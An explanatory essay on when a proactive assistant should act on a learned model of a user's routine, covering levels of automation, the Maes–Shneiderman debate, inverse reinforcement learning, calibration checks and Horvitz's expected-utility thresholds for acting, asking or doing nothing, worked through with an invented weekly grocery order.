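# Whose Judgement Should Prevail When an Assistant Acts on a Model of the User's Routine

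## What it means for an assistant to act on a user's routine

A proactive assistant is software that learns what a user usually does and does some of it for her before she asks. It relies on a routine model, which is a statistical model of what she does in each situation, learned from her past behaviour. Examples include thermostats that learn a household's hours and assistants that reorder groceries, move meetings or send out invoices. When the software acts first, its designers' judgement, built into the model and the settings, replaces the user's own. Somebody has to settle when this transfer of authority is acceptable and how she can take the decision back.

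In an invented example, an assistant has access to a woman's account at an online supermarket. She placed the same grocery order on 46 of the last 50 Thursdays, or 92%. It is Thursday again and she has not yet ordered. The assistant can place the usual order, ask her about it, or do nothing.

Buying the basket unasked would be a proactive act, meaning one based on a prediction rather than a request for that particular act. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a workshop proposal, the human-computer interaction researchers Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that people apply the word "proactive" equally to simple reminders and to systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. The difference matters on Thursday because only a reminder would leave the user to decide whether to buy the basket.

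### Why a good prediction does not settle who decides

It is easy to confuse what the user usually does with what she wants today or what would be good for her. The 50 Thursdays are a record of what she usually does. She may want something different today because she is going away for the weekend, has a friend coming to dinner, or is tired of the same soup. What is good for her may differ from both. Suppose the usual basket is full of ready meals and she has meant for months to start cooking. Repeating the order helps to keep her in a habit she would like to drop, but an assistant that swaps the ready meals for vegetables is acting on a belief about her welfare that the purchase record does not support.

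The 92% describes Thursdays in general, and she may know something about this one. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argues in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) that optimisation software is brittle because it can account only for the quantifiable variables its designers identified beforehand. A purchase history doesn't record that a friend rang this morning. A model that predicts the usual basket every week can score 92% and still fail in every case that matters, because it is right on the 46 Thursdays when she bought the usual basket and wrong on all four when she chose differently.

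Cummings writes that many control engineers see the human as a mere disturbance in the system, to be designed out if possible. On that view, the four Thursdays are noise around a strong signal. To the user, though, they may be the only weeks when she thought about the shopping.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle who has the authority to decide. A waiter who can always guess what a regular will order still may not charge him for the meal before he has sat down. The user pays for the groceries and has to live with them, so her claim to decide does not weaken as the model improves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it operates without the user's involvement, as a choice that developers can make separately from its capability. The paper illustrates this by sketching how one research agent, with its capability held fixed, would handle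 the same request about the economic effects of generative AI at five levels of autonomy. An assistant could likewise use a routine model that is right 92% of the time to remind the user, ask her a question or make a purchase.

The user's regularity still matters. If the next 50 Thursdays resemble the last 50, an assistant that asks every week will ask the user 50 times and get a "yes" 46 times, to catch four exceptions. That burden on the user is the best reason to look at other ways she might keep the last word.

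### Four points at which the user's judgement can prevail

The earliest is a rule set in advance. For example, the user tells the assistant to place the usual order each Thursday unless her calendar shows that she is away. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) discusses Kasbah, an electronic marketplace from the MIT Media Laboratory that ran on rules of this kind. A student selling a second-hand CD could tell a Kasbah agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold its price until close to the end. The agent then haggled without showing him the individual offers, but every sale fell within the limits he had chosen. A rule works well only if the user anticipates the exceptions, though, and few people can foresee every Thursday on which they will want something else.

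With approval before the act, the assistant shows her the basket and buys nothing until she agrees. With a veto during the act, it tells her at noon that it will order at six, and she can stop it until then. If she doesn't look at her phone, she gets no groceries under approval but the usual ones under a veto.

The user's last chance to intervene is to reverse the act afterwards. The assistant places an order and tells her, and she cancels it or sends the goods back. This works only if she notices in time and the shop allows it. Cancelling an order may take her a minute, but she cannot take back an invoice that the customer has already read. Vetoes and reversals are both overrides, meaning any step the user takes to stop, reverse or change what the assistant does.

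A system that asks first has a *human in the loop*, which means it does not act until a person approves. A system with a *human on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The noon announcement puts the shopper on the loop, provided that she is watching. Cummings reports that people find it very hard to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes on continuous tasks such as flying. The shopper instead has to spot one message a week among all the others, but in both cases a person may fail to use a veto because they are not paying attention.

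### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded these arrangements since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied people who remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked, among other things, how performance depends on the degree of automation. A ten-level scale that designers still use comes from their report. The table paraphrases the later version that Cummings gives and places the grocery order at three of the levels.

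| Level | What the computer does | The Thursday order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Recommends one | |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | The assistant shows the usual basket and buys it once she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It announces at noon that it will buy at six |
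| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It buys, then sends her the receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | |

Levels 5 and 6 correspond to approval and veto. Level 7 is close to reversal, but it guarantees only that the user hears about the order, not that she can still undo it. A rule set in advance has no level of its own. Suppose a user has told her assistant to buy the usual basket every Thursday and send her the receipt, and her neighbour's assistant began doing the same because its model's confidence was high enough. Both assistants operate at level 7, so the level doesn't show that the user made the decision herself while her neighbour only found out about it.

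*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scheme by adding types to the levels. It splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. This suits the grocery order much better than levels alone. The assistant might collect the purchase history and forecast the basket by itself, propose a single order, and pay only when the user agrees. Another user might want to choose every item herself but never type in a delivery address again. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The shopper who used to write a list now checks one that software has written, a different task that she may do less carefully.

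Cummings notes that critics fault such scales for dividing work between human and computer while offering little guidance on how the two might collaborate. She agrees that the scales are imperfect, but adds that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria; they gave engineers a language for comparing designs. Newer scales define each level by the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is an operator at the lowest level and an observer at the highest. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, adopts those levels. It describes the operator as directing every action and the observer as able only to monitor, and it calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

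An assistant can change levels over time. Zargham and colleagues, citing a 2008 study of trust in adaptive agents, write that users typically prefer to keep control at first and accept more initiative as they get to know a system. Our shopper's assistant might spend its first months at level 5 and move to level 6 when she tells it to.

### The debate between Maes and Shneiderman

At two conferences in early 1997, Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman debated whether software should take the initiative at all. Maes, whose group at MIT had built Kasbah, argued for agents that learn and act. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, works in quick, reversible steps and sees each result immediately.

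Maes argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. By 1997 they faced a World Wide Web that changed without them, whereas twenty years earlier a computer had held only what its one user put there. Many users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of was growing. Her best argument applies even if interfaces are perfect. She would not repair her car's engine even with a perfect interface for doing so, because she does not want to do that job. Similarly, a user who buys groceries online still has to visit the supermarket's website every week, however well made it is. Maes granted that delegation means giving up control over details, as one does with a mechanic, but she insisted that users must understand what the agent does and be able to bypass it.

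Her agents were to know the user's "habits, preferences, and interests". Her examples show that by interests she meant subjects a person follows, such as scuba diving, rather than what would be good for the person. Her list therefore does not match the division between habit, wish and welfare, because it leaves out welfare.

Shneiderman argued that people will take responsibility for what a system does if they understand it, can predict it and feel in control of it. Operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation when they cannot tell what it will do, even when it might have helped them. He also doubted that a programmer could anticipate what a user will notice. When his group plotted about 4,700 juvenile justice cases on one screen, they saw odd lines that looked like a bug. The lines turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county, a pattern nobody had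 thought to look for.

Shneiderman drew a smaller example from a mishap at the second conference. A colleague of Maes's took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all of them came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself for not explaining this, the photographer for how he used the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer for poor feedback. An unwanted grocery delivery would raise the same question of how to divide the blame among the user, the assistant's maker and the shop.

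Neither speaker had much evidence beyond demonstrations, and Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. Maes acknowledged that she had worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. An unwanted Thursday order costs money, so her case extends to it only as far as the user can cheaply undo it. Shneiderman's point about responsibility applies fully to the order, but his point about unexpected patterns applies much less, since there is little to discover in a weekly basket.

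By the end they had moved closer. Maes called the two approaches complementary, and Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software may adapt below the surface, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, so long as what the user sees stays predictable. The driver still has to start the engine, though. A shop following Shneiderman's principles could offer a button that repeats the usual order, with any amount of learning behind it, but the user would have to press it. An assistant following Maes's principles would press it for her. With the button she has to remember to order on 46 Thursdays, and with the assistant she risks an unwanted order on four. Which is worse depends on the order and on the person. A later essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, proposed interweaving direct control with automation rather than choosing one over the other.

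Maes's 1997 agents mostly made recommendations. In autumn 2026, personal assistants that act on their own initiative reached the mass market. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta's Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times in little over a month, and that Instinct, a startup's invitation-only rival, was growing fast. Meta is working with Instacart, a grocery-delivery service.

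## Finding out what the routine model can and cannot predict

The 92% for the Thursday order comes from counting. Counting works for one act a week, but in many routines each step depends on the last, as when a parent leaves work, drives to the school, collects a child and takes her home. *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior* (Nikola Banovic and colleagues, 2016) describes routines as actions that people perform in the situations that trigger them. A model of a routine therefore has to connect situations with actions, not just list someone's most frequent actions.

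### How software learns a routine

Dey, Banovic and Mankoff (2018) set out the method in detail in a patent application, *Data Processing System for Generating Data Structures*. They first turn a log of behaviour into pairs of situations and actions, then fit these into a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. It has states (the situations), actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state to represent what the person gets out of it. "Markov" means that only the current state matters, however the person arrived there. If it matters that she has already eaten breakfast, the state has to include that fact.

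The log records states and actions, and counting how often each state follows a given state and action gives the transition probabilities. The log does not record rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that maximises a known reward.

The difficulty is that too many rewards would. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, since no choice is then better than another. They resolve the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions that match the record, take the most spread out, so that the model contains no preference the record does not require. When each action has one certain outcome, this gives

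$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^{\top} f_{\zeta}}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here ζ is a path (a whole sequence of states and actions). f<sub>ζ</sub> counts the path's features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The weights θ give the reward for one unit of each feature, so the exponent is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every possible path, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

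Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The software starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how often the model would produce each feature, and adjusts the weights until these frequencies match the record. For example, the Thursday order can be modelled with a single feature, "buys the usual basket", and a reward of zero for anything else. With a weight of 0, the model predicts the usual basket on 25 Thursdays out of 50. A weight of 1 gives about 37 and a weight of 2 gives 44. The adjustment stops at a weight of about 2.44, where the prediction matches the recorded 46.

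The 2.44 is the natural logarithm of 46/4, so in this small case the method only gives the counts in another form. It becomes useful in longer routines, because a single weight, such as the one on left turns, applies at thousands of junctions, including ones where the driver has never been.

Dey and colleagues use a later version called maximum causal entropy, because people do not fully control what follows from their actions. A parent who leaves work at five may or may not reach the school within the hour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that maximising ordinary entropy in such cases would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal version counts only the spread in the person's own choices, given what she could know when she made them. The probability of action *a* in state *s* becomes

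$$P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

where Q is the reward of the action plus the expected value of what comes after it, and V is the logarithm of the sum of e<sup>Q</sup> over all the actions open to her. When every action has only one possible outcome, the two versions are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

### How well such models predict

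Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. Given the start and destination of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A planner that always chose the fastest route matched 72%. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reports that the match rose to 83% on a slightly different test when the researchers added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion.

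Dey and colleagues report results for two different kinds of routine. For daily schedules, they used 149 days of minute-by-minute location data covering every member of three two-parent families. Each state combined the day, the hour, the person's place and whether the person had just arrived, stayed or set off. The possible actions were to stay or to go somewhere. The model predicted the next action correctly 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a simple table of the most frequent action in each state and 51% for always guessing the most common action overall. The median family had 14,113 possible combinations of state features, so a table built from a few months of data has little or no data in many of its rows. The researchers think their model did better because it generalises from small samples.

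The driving data came from 22 people who drove their own cars for three weeks and crossed 49,690 intersections. The model predicted 54% of their actions, such as how hard they pressed a pedal, and the simple table predicted 58%. Dey and colleagues suggest that the training data happened to resemble the test data. They still prefer their model because it should be less likely to overfit, that is, to learn accidents of the data as if they were patterns. Their argument is reasonable, but this test doesn't support it. Ziebart and colleagues found only a modest gain over a basic Markov model when they modelled how 12,248 Americans spent a day. Their method needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a day's activities, against 122.6 for the Markov model, and fewer bits mean better prediction. Anyone who buys or builds a routine model therefore has reason to check how much better it predicts than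 a table of counts.

Dey and colleagues wanted more than accuracy, and also showed the learned patterns to researchers who work with behavioural data. Three of the researchers saw that one parent dropped a child off but never collected the child, and correctly concluded that the other parent did the pickup. People who can inspect a model in this way have a chance to notice when it has learned something wrong.

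### Choices that give no sign in advance

*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) presents SLaTe-PRO, a system that predicts which objects a person will move in the next half hour, and where, so that a household robot could fetch things before anyone asks for them. The researchers used a modified version of HOMER, a dataset of simulated households based on crowdsourced scripts of everyday activities. It covers three households and 24 activities, from brushing teeth to socialising. For each household, they trained the system on 60 days and tested it on ten new days.

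The evaluation used F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted movements that happened) with recall (the share of actual movements that the system predicted). A perfect system scores 1. The best earlier system scored 0.43. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.52 from object positions alone and 0.57 when it also received labels for the person's activities. Letting it ask questions raised the score to 0.60.

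These averages cover a wide range. The score was 0.97 for toothpaste, which one simulated resident used within a few minutes of the same time each day. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.43 on activities whose start times varied by more than an hour, and these activities accounted for 30% of all object movements. Some choices, such as cereal or oatmeal for breakfast, often had no observable cue. Patel and colleagues found that even with a complete record of the household, a model could do no better than chance on many of these choices, because it could only guess from past frequencies.

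The researchers scripted many of the breakfast alternatives themselves, so such choices may be more or less common in a real kitchen, but the problem is still real. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* lists reasons why behaviour looks uncertain to an observer: the person may act on information the observer lacks, her choices may be partly random, and chance may affect the outcome. A better sensor or access to her calendar can help with missing information, but neither will help if she picks her breakfast on a whim.

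Teixeira and colleagues describe a technique, due to Song and colleagues, that uses entropy to estimate the highest accuracy an ideal model could reach on a given record of someone's movements. The limit applies to that record, so adding a calendar to the purchase history can change the limit for the Thursday order.

When no cue exists, the assistant can ask. Asking questions raised SLaTe-PRO's score on the least consistent activities from 0.43 to 0.49, although the simulated residents answered every question correctly. It also helped that the system could choose not to predict some events. One simulated resident watched television at random times, and the older system kept asking about the remote control all afternoon. SLaTe-PRO stopped trying to predict when he would want the remote and only put it back.

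### What the average of 92% hides

The 50 Thursdays in the shopper's record include five that fell in holiday weeks. Sorting them gives a different picture from the average.

| Thursdays | Number | Usual order | Share | What a model blind to holidays predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 45 | 44 | 98% | 92% |
| Holiday weeks | 5 | 2 | 40% | 92% |
| All weeks | 50 | 46 | 92% | 92% |

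*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated probabilities and the results, so about 90% of the acts it predicts at 90% should turn out to be wanted. The shopper's model is exactly calibrated over the whole year, as the bottom row shows, but it is slightly too cautious in ordinary weeks and badly overconfident in holiday weeks. The model is misspecified, which means it leaves out or misdescribes something that matters to her choice. Once the state includes whether she is on holiday, the reward for the usual basket is 3.8 in ordinary weeks and −0.4 in holiday weeks, so the model now ranks something else higher when she is on holiday.

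A calibration check by context finds such errors. The designer stores each prediction before the outcome is known, groups the predictions by circumstances the assistant could observe beforehand, and compares the average predicted probability in each group with how often the predicted event happened. The check should use probabilities because accuracy barely improves when the model takes context into account. A model that always predicts the usual basket is right on 46 Thursdays, and one that predicts it only in ordinary weeks is right on 47. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), is better when lower, and it falls from 0.074 to 0.044.

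If the four exceptions had fallen at random among the 50 Thursdays, three or more would have landed in the five holiday weeks about once in 500 times. That is good evidence that holidays matter, even with only five of them. However, an assistant that tests hundreds of contexts, such as rain, payday or football on television, will probably find some cluster like this by accident. The holiday pattern is more credible than most because there is an obvious reason for a holiday to change what someone eats.

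We can be much more certain that holidays matter than about how often she wants the usual order on holiday. Two out of five is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% to 99.9% for the ordinary weeks. A designer should therefore take the 40% to mean that the rate is lower on holiday, but by an unknown amount.

An assistant that uses a language model to read her mail and calendar might detect the holiday from a hotel confirmation, even if no programmer had defined what a holiday is. This would ease the problem Cummings raised, that software can account only for variables its designers chose in advance. But if such an assistant reports that it is 95% sure, that figure may not come from counting her Thursdays. The designer has to check it against results in the same way, and should include weeks when the mail was misleading,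 such as when she later cancelled a booking.

The assistant's own purchases can also make the check unreliable. Once it starts placing the order, the usual basket arriving on a Thursday no longer shows what she would have bought. If the software counts each of these weeks as a success, its record will improve even if she has just stopped looking at the orders. The designer needs some weeks when she still chooses for herself, or at least clear evidence that she reviewed the order.

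### Why a correct prediction may not be what she wants

Even if the model, with holidays included, predicts her purchases almost perfectly, it would be a mistake to treat the learned reward as a measure of what she wants. Ziebart and colleagues show that when the model's features match the record, it performs as well as the person "regardless of the actual reward weights" she is trying to satisfy. Good predictions therefore do not show that the software has found her reasons. Adding the same amount to the reward of every option also leaves this one-step model's predictions unchanged, so a shopper who loves both baskets on offer and another who dislikes both can end up with identical models.

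To infer preferences from behaviour, the designer has to assume something about how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual assumptions, including that a reward function can represent the person's preferences and that she tends to pick actions of higher value. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that the people in the data act optimally or nearly so. That may be fair for professional fraudsters, who want money and drop what doesn't work, but it is less safe for someone reordering her groceries at the end of a working day. The assumption can fail in at least five ways, each of which tends to leave some trace in the data.

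The ready meals that the shopper means to give up are an example of a bad habit. Her wish to change shows up as a series of brief departures in the same direction. She buys fresh vegetables for two weeks in January and again in April, each time returning to her old basket. A model that treats these weeks as noise discards the best evidence of what she would like to change. Banovic and colleagues hoped that routine models would help people improve their bad habits, and a 2017 follow-up, summarised in make4all's *Modeling & Generating Routines*, used them to show drivers their own aggressive driving. The driving data did not by itself show which habits were bad. To tell aggressive routines from others, the researchers relied on a questionnaire and on drivers' reports of their own traffic violations. An assistant that notices the vegetables has a reason to ask the shopper about them.

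A user may buy the cheap coffee every week because the shop keeps running out of the one she likes. Inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes that the available actions are known. If the software wrongly treats the better coffee as available, it will infer that she rejected it. If she switches as soon as the better coffee is back in stock, or when her salary arrives, that suggests a constraint was forcing her choice. A purchase log cannot show the constraint unless someone also records what was sold out and what it cost.

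A new job, a baby or a diagnosis can end a routine within a week while the yearly average barely moves. The exceptions then cluster at the end of the record. Suppose a neighbour also placed the usual order on 46 of 50 Thursdays, but missed the last four. Her average is still 92%, even though her rate over the last four weeks is zero. The designer should compare the latest weeks with earlier ones, and test the model on weeks that come after those it was trained on, because a test that mixes old and new days can miss the change. The HOMER households could not reveal such a change either, because their routines never change.

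If the shopper's partner uses the same login, the record combines two people's orders, and neither person may want the average basket. The signs of a shared account are two separate patterns, with different devices, hours and perhaps brands of coffee, and predictions that improve sharply once the model takes into account who is ordering. Dey and colleagues avoided this problem in their family data by tracking each member separately. Supermarket accounts usually don't separate household members, so the assistant may have to find out whose approval it needs.

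Probabilities based on too few cases are unreliable, but a model can still give one to two decimal places for a situation that has occurred once or never. Such a figure jumps with each new case. One more holiday would move the 40% to either 33% or 50%, while another ordinary week would move the 98% by about two points at most. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count, so that one success out of one gives 67% instead of 100%. Models that generalise from similar situations need particular care because they produce confident figures where there are no cases at all. Over-general rules caused trouble in Electric Elves, an early project on office assistants. Weekly routines also take a long time to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that she wants an order more than 95% of the time takes 59 Thursdays without an exception.

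### Deciding which predictions are good enough to act on

An assistant that orders groceries and moves meetings needs a separate check for each, because success at one is not evidence of success at the other. A designer can check each kind of act in the following order.

1. Write down exactly what the model predicts, such as "she will buy this basket today", and what the assistant would do about it. Set aside the most recent weeks for testing.
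2. Compare the model with a table of counts. If it does no better, use the table, which is easier to inspect.
3. Sort the test predictions by contexts that the assistant can recognise beforehand and that have a plausible reason to matter. In each, compare the stated probability with the result and note the number of cases.
4. Work from the low end of the plausible range when there are few cases. If a context has only a handful, treat the answer as unknown.
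5. Look for the signs of a bad habit, a forced choice, a changed life or a shared account. If one appears, ask the user what it means before acting on the prediction.
6. Stop trying to predict choices that show no cue after a fair search. Ask about them if they matter, and otherwise leave them to her.
7. Repeat the check at intervals and after any change in her circumstances, leaving out weeks in which the assistant acted and she did not review the result.

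The shopper's ordinary weeks pass the count by context, since the prediction held in 44 of 45 (98%), with a plausible low end of 88%. The one miss has no visible cause, and the assistant should expect another like it from time to time. The holiday weeks fail at the fourth step, so the assistant should not act on a prediction for them. Before the assistant buys anything in an ordinary week, the designer still has to confirm that only the shopper uses the account and test the 98% on new Thursdays, because that figure comes from the same weeks that revealed the split between ordinary and holiday weeks. Even if the 98% is confirmed, whether the assistant should buy the basket also depends on how much trouble a wrong order would cause her.

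## Choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing

One calculation can account for both a prediction and the harm done if it is wrong. The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied this idea from decision theory to software that acts unasked. Writing at Microsoft two years after the debate between Maes and Shneiderman, he hoped to combine learning agents with direct manipulation. Under his rule, software acts by itself only if acting has a higher expected utility for the user than not acting. He then added the option of asking her.

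### LookOut, a calendar assistant that could act or ask

Horvitz tried the rule in LookOut, a prototype that ran on top of the mail and calendar program Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that his team had first trained on roughly 500 messages about scheduling and 500 about other things. After that, if the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as a new training example of a scheduling message.

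When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. When it was in the middle, LookOut asked whether she wanted help, and when it was high, LookOut found a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which she could correct before saving. If the message gave no exact time, LookOut opened the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to her. If it guessed wrong, she had to do little more than close a window.

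Users could also keep LookOut in a manual mode, where it acted only when they clicked its icon. In that mode, they could have it put a red tick on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted on its own. A grocery assistant could do the same for its first few months by listing the baskets it would have bought without buying them.

LookOut had default utilities, but users could replace them with their own. The software then calculated new thresholds for asking and acting. Users who did not want to think about utilities could set the two thresholds directly.

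### How the rule works

Horvitz writes *G* for the user having a certain goal, such as buying the usual basket today, and *p* for the probability of *G* given the evidence. *A* stands for acting, *¬A* for not acting and *D* for dialogue, which means asking her. The value to her of an act she did not want is then *u(A,¬G)*, and the other outcomes follow the same pattern. The expected utilities are

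$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

and the software takes whichever choice has the highest. On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. Doing nothing normally comes out best at the left edge, where she certainly does not have the goal, and acting normally comes out best at the right. Asking usually falls between them at both edges. A needless question bothers her less than an unwanted act, but if she wants the act she would rather have it done than answer a question about it.

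If asking is cheap enough, its line is the highest somewhere in the middle. It then crosses the line for doing nothing at one probability and the line for acting at a higher one. The higher crossing is the *action threshold*, the probability that the user wants an act above which acting is better than the alternatives. Setting *eu(A)* equal to *eu(D)* and solving for *p* gives

$$p^{*}_{D,A} = \frac{u(D,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(D,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(D,G)]}$$

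The numerator is what she loses if the assistant acts instead of asking and she did not want the act. The last bracket is what she gains if she did. The threshold for asking comes from the same formula, with asking in the place of acting and doing nothing in the place of asking:

$$p^{*}_{\neg A,D} = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(D,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(D,\neg G)] + [u(D,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

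### The Thursday order, worked through

Suppose the shopper values the outcomes as follows. The values are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Choice | If she wants the order | If she does not | Expected utility | At p = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p | 0.93 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.1p | 0.84 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.44 |

An unwanted order scores 0.1 because she has to cancel it or send the goods back. Doing nothing when she wanted the order scores 0.4 because she may still remember to place it herself. Asking leads to the right outcome in both columns, but its score drops by 0.15 for the interruption.

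The formulas give thresholds of 0.25 and 0.81. The assistant should do nothing below 0.25, ask between the two thresholds, and order above 0.81. The yearly average is 0.92, so it orders.

If the assistant couldn't ask, it would have to choose between ordering and doing nothing, and the lines for those two choices cross at 0.57. It would buy every basket with a probability between 0.57 and 0.81, where a question would have served the shopper better. Designs with only two choices are common. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests when an agent should contribute to a group chat, recent proactive agents often have a gate that decides whether to speak. Such a gate could decide whether to interrupt the shopper, but the assistant would still need a way to decide whether to buy her groceries.

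If the shop gives no refunds and an unwanted order is worth −2 to her, ordering has an expected utility of −2 + 3p, and the action threshold rises to 0.95. At p = 0.92, ordering is worth 0.76 and asking is still worth 0.84, so the assistant now asks. Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from zero to one, which excludes −2, but adding 2 to every value and dividing by 3 brings them all into that range without changing either threshold.

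The values need not be exact. With the rest of the table unchanged, the value of an unwanted order could fall to −0.97 before the assistant should stop ordering at a prediction of 0.92. Only close cases need more care. *PRISM* (2026), a framework for proactive agents, decides by expected utility and saves effort by switching to slower reasoning only near the threshold. A prediction of 0.92 is well above a threshold of 0.81, but it is close enough to a threshold of 0.95 that the assistant has reason to check her calendar again before deciding.

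The 0.92 is an average of 0.98 in ordinary weeks and 0.40 in holiday weeks. In ordinary weeks, the assistant can order if the shop gives refunds, because even the low end of the plausible range, 0.88, is above the threshold of 0.81. If the shop does not give refunds, the threshold of 0.95 falls inside the range, and the assistant should keep asking until it has seen more Thursdays. In holiday weeks, it should ask, because 0.40 lies between the thresholds for doing nothing and ordering. The same is true if it treats the holiday rate as unknown and uses 0.5. The user's answer also adds a sixth holiday week to the record, a benefit which the formula doesn't include.

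Adding up the values over the 50 recorded Thursdays shows what the split is worth.

| Policy | Questions | Total value with refunds | Total value without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Ask every week | 50 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Order every week | 0 | 46.4 | 38.0 |
| Order in ordinary weeks, ask in holiday weeks | 5 | 48.1 | 46.0 |

Asking five well-placed questions works better than asking 50 or none, whether or not the shop gives refunds. The totals make the last policy look somewhat better than it is, because the holiday pattern came from these same 50 weeks.

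### What moves the thresholds

Each value depends on circumstances, so the thresholds can differ from one Thursday to the next. Each row of the table below changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Circumstance | Changed value | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| The shop gives no refund | Unwanted order: −2 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| She can cancel free with one tap | Unwanted order: 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
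| The last delivery slot is about to close | Doing nothing when she wants the order: 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| She is in a meeting | Cost of a question: 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| The question takes only a glance | Cost of a question: 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Reversibility has the largest effect on the action threshold, moving it between 0.50 and 0.95 for the same prediction. A designer who negotiates free cancellation with the shop may therefore achieve more than one who improves the model. But free cancellation helps only if the user notices the order in time. If she tends to find out when the van arrives, 0.6 is too generous.

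Horvitz observes that a rushed user loses more when the software fails to act. In the table, urgency lowers the threshold for asking but doesn't change the threshold for acting, which depends only on the values of acting and asking. Urgency affects the action threshold only if asking causes a delay. If the user might answer after the slot has closed, asking when she wants the order could be worth 0.65 instead of 0.85, and the action threshold would then fall to 0.65. How long to wait for an answer and what to do without one are separate decisions.

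The threshold for acting can rise or fall when the user is busy. LookOut's unwanted help opened a window on top of whatever the user was doing, so Horvitz reasoned that it did more harm when she was deep in another task, and that the threshold should then rise. With a grocery order, a question disturbs a busy shopper but placing the order does not, so the threshold falls to 0.69 during a meeting. Taken literally, this rule would have the assistant spend her money more freely when she is paying least attention. It is usually better to wait, since an order that can be placed at any time before six does not need an answer at noon.

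Horvitz also had LookOut wait before offering help. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages, and LookOut used this curve to set its delay. It could also fit the delay to one user's habits or use a fixed delay that the user chose.

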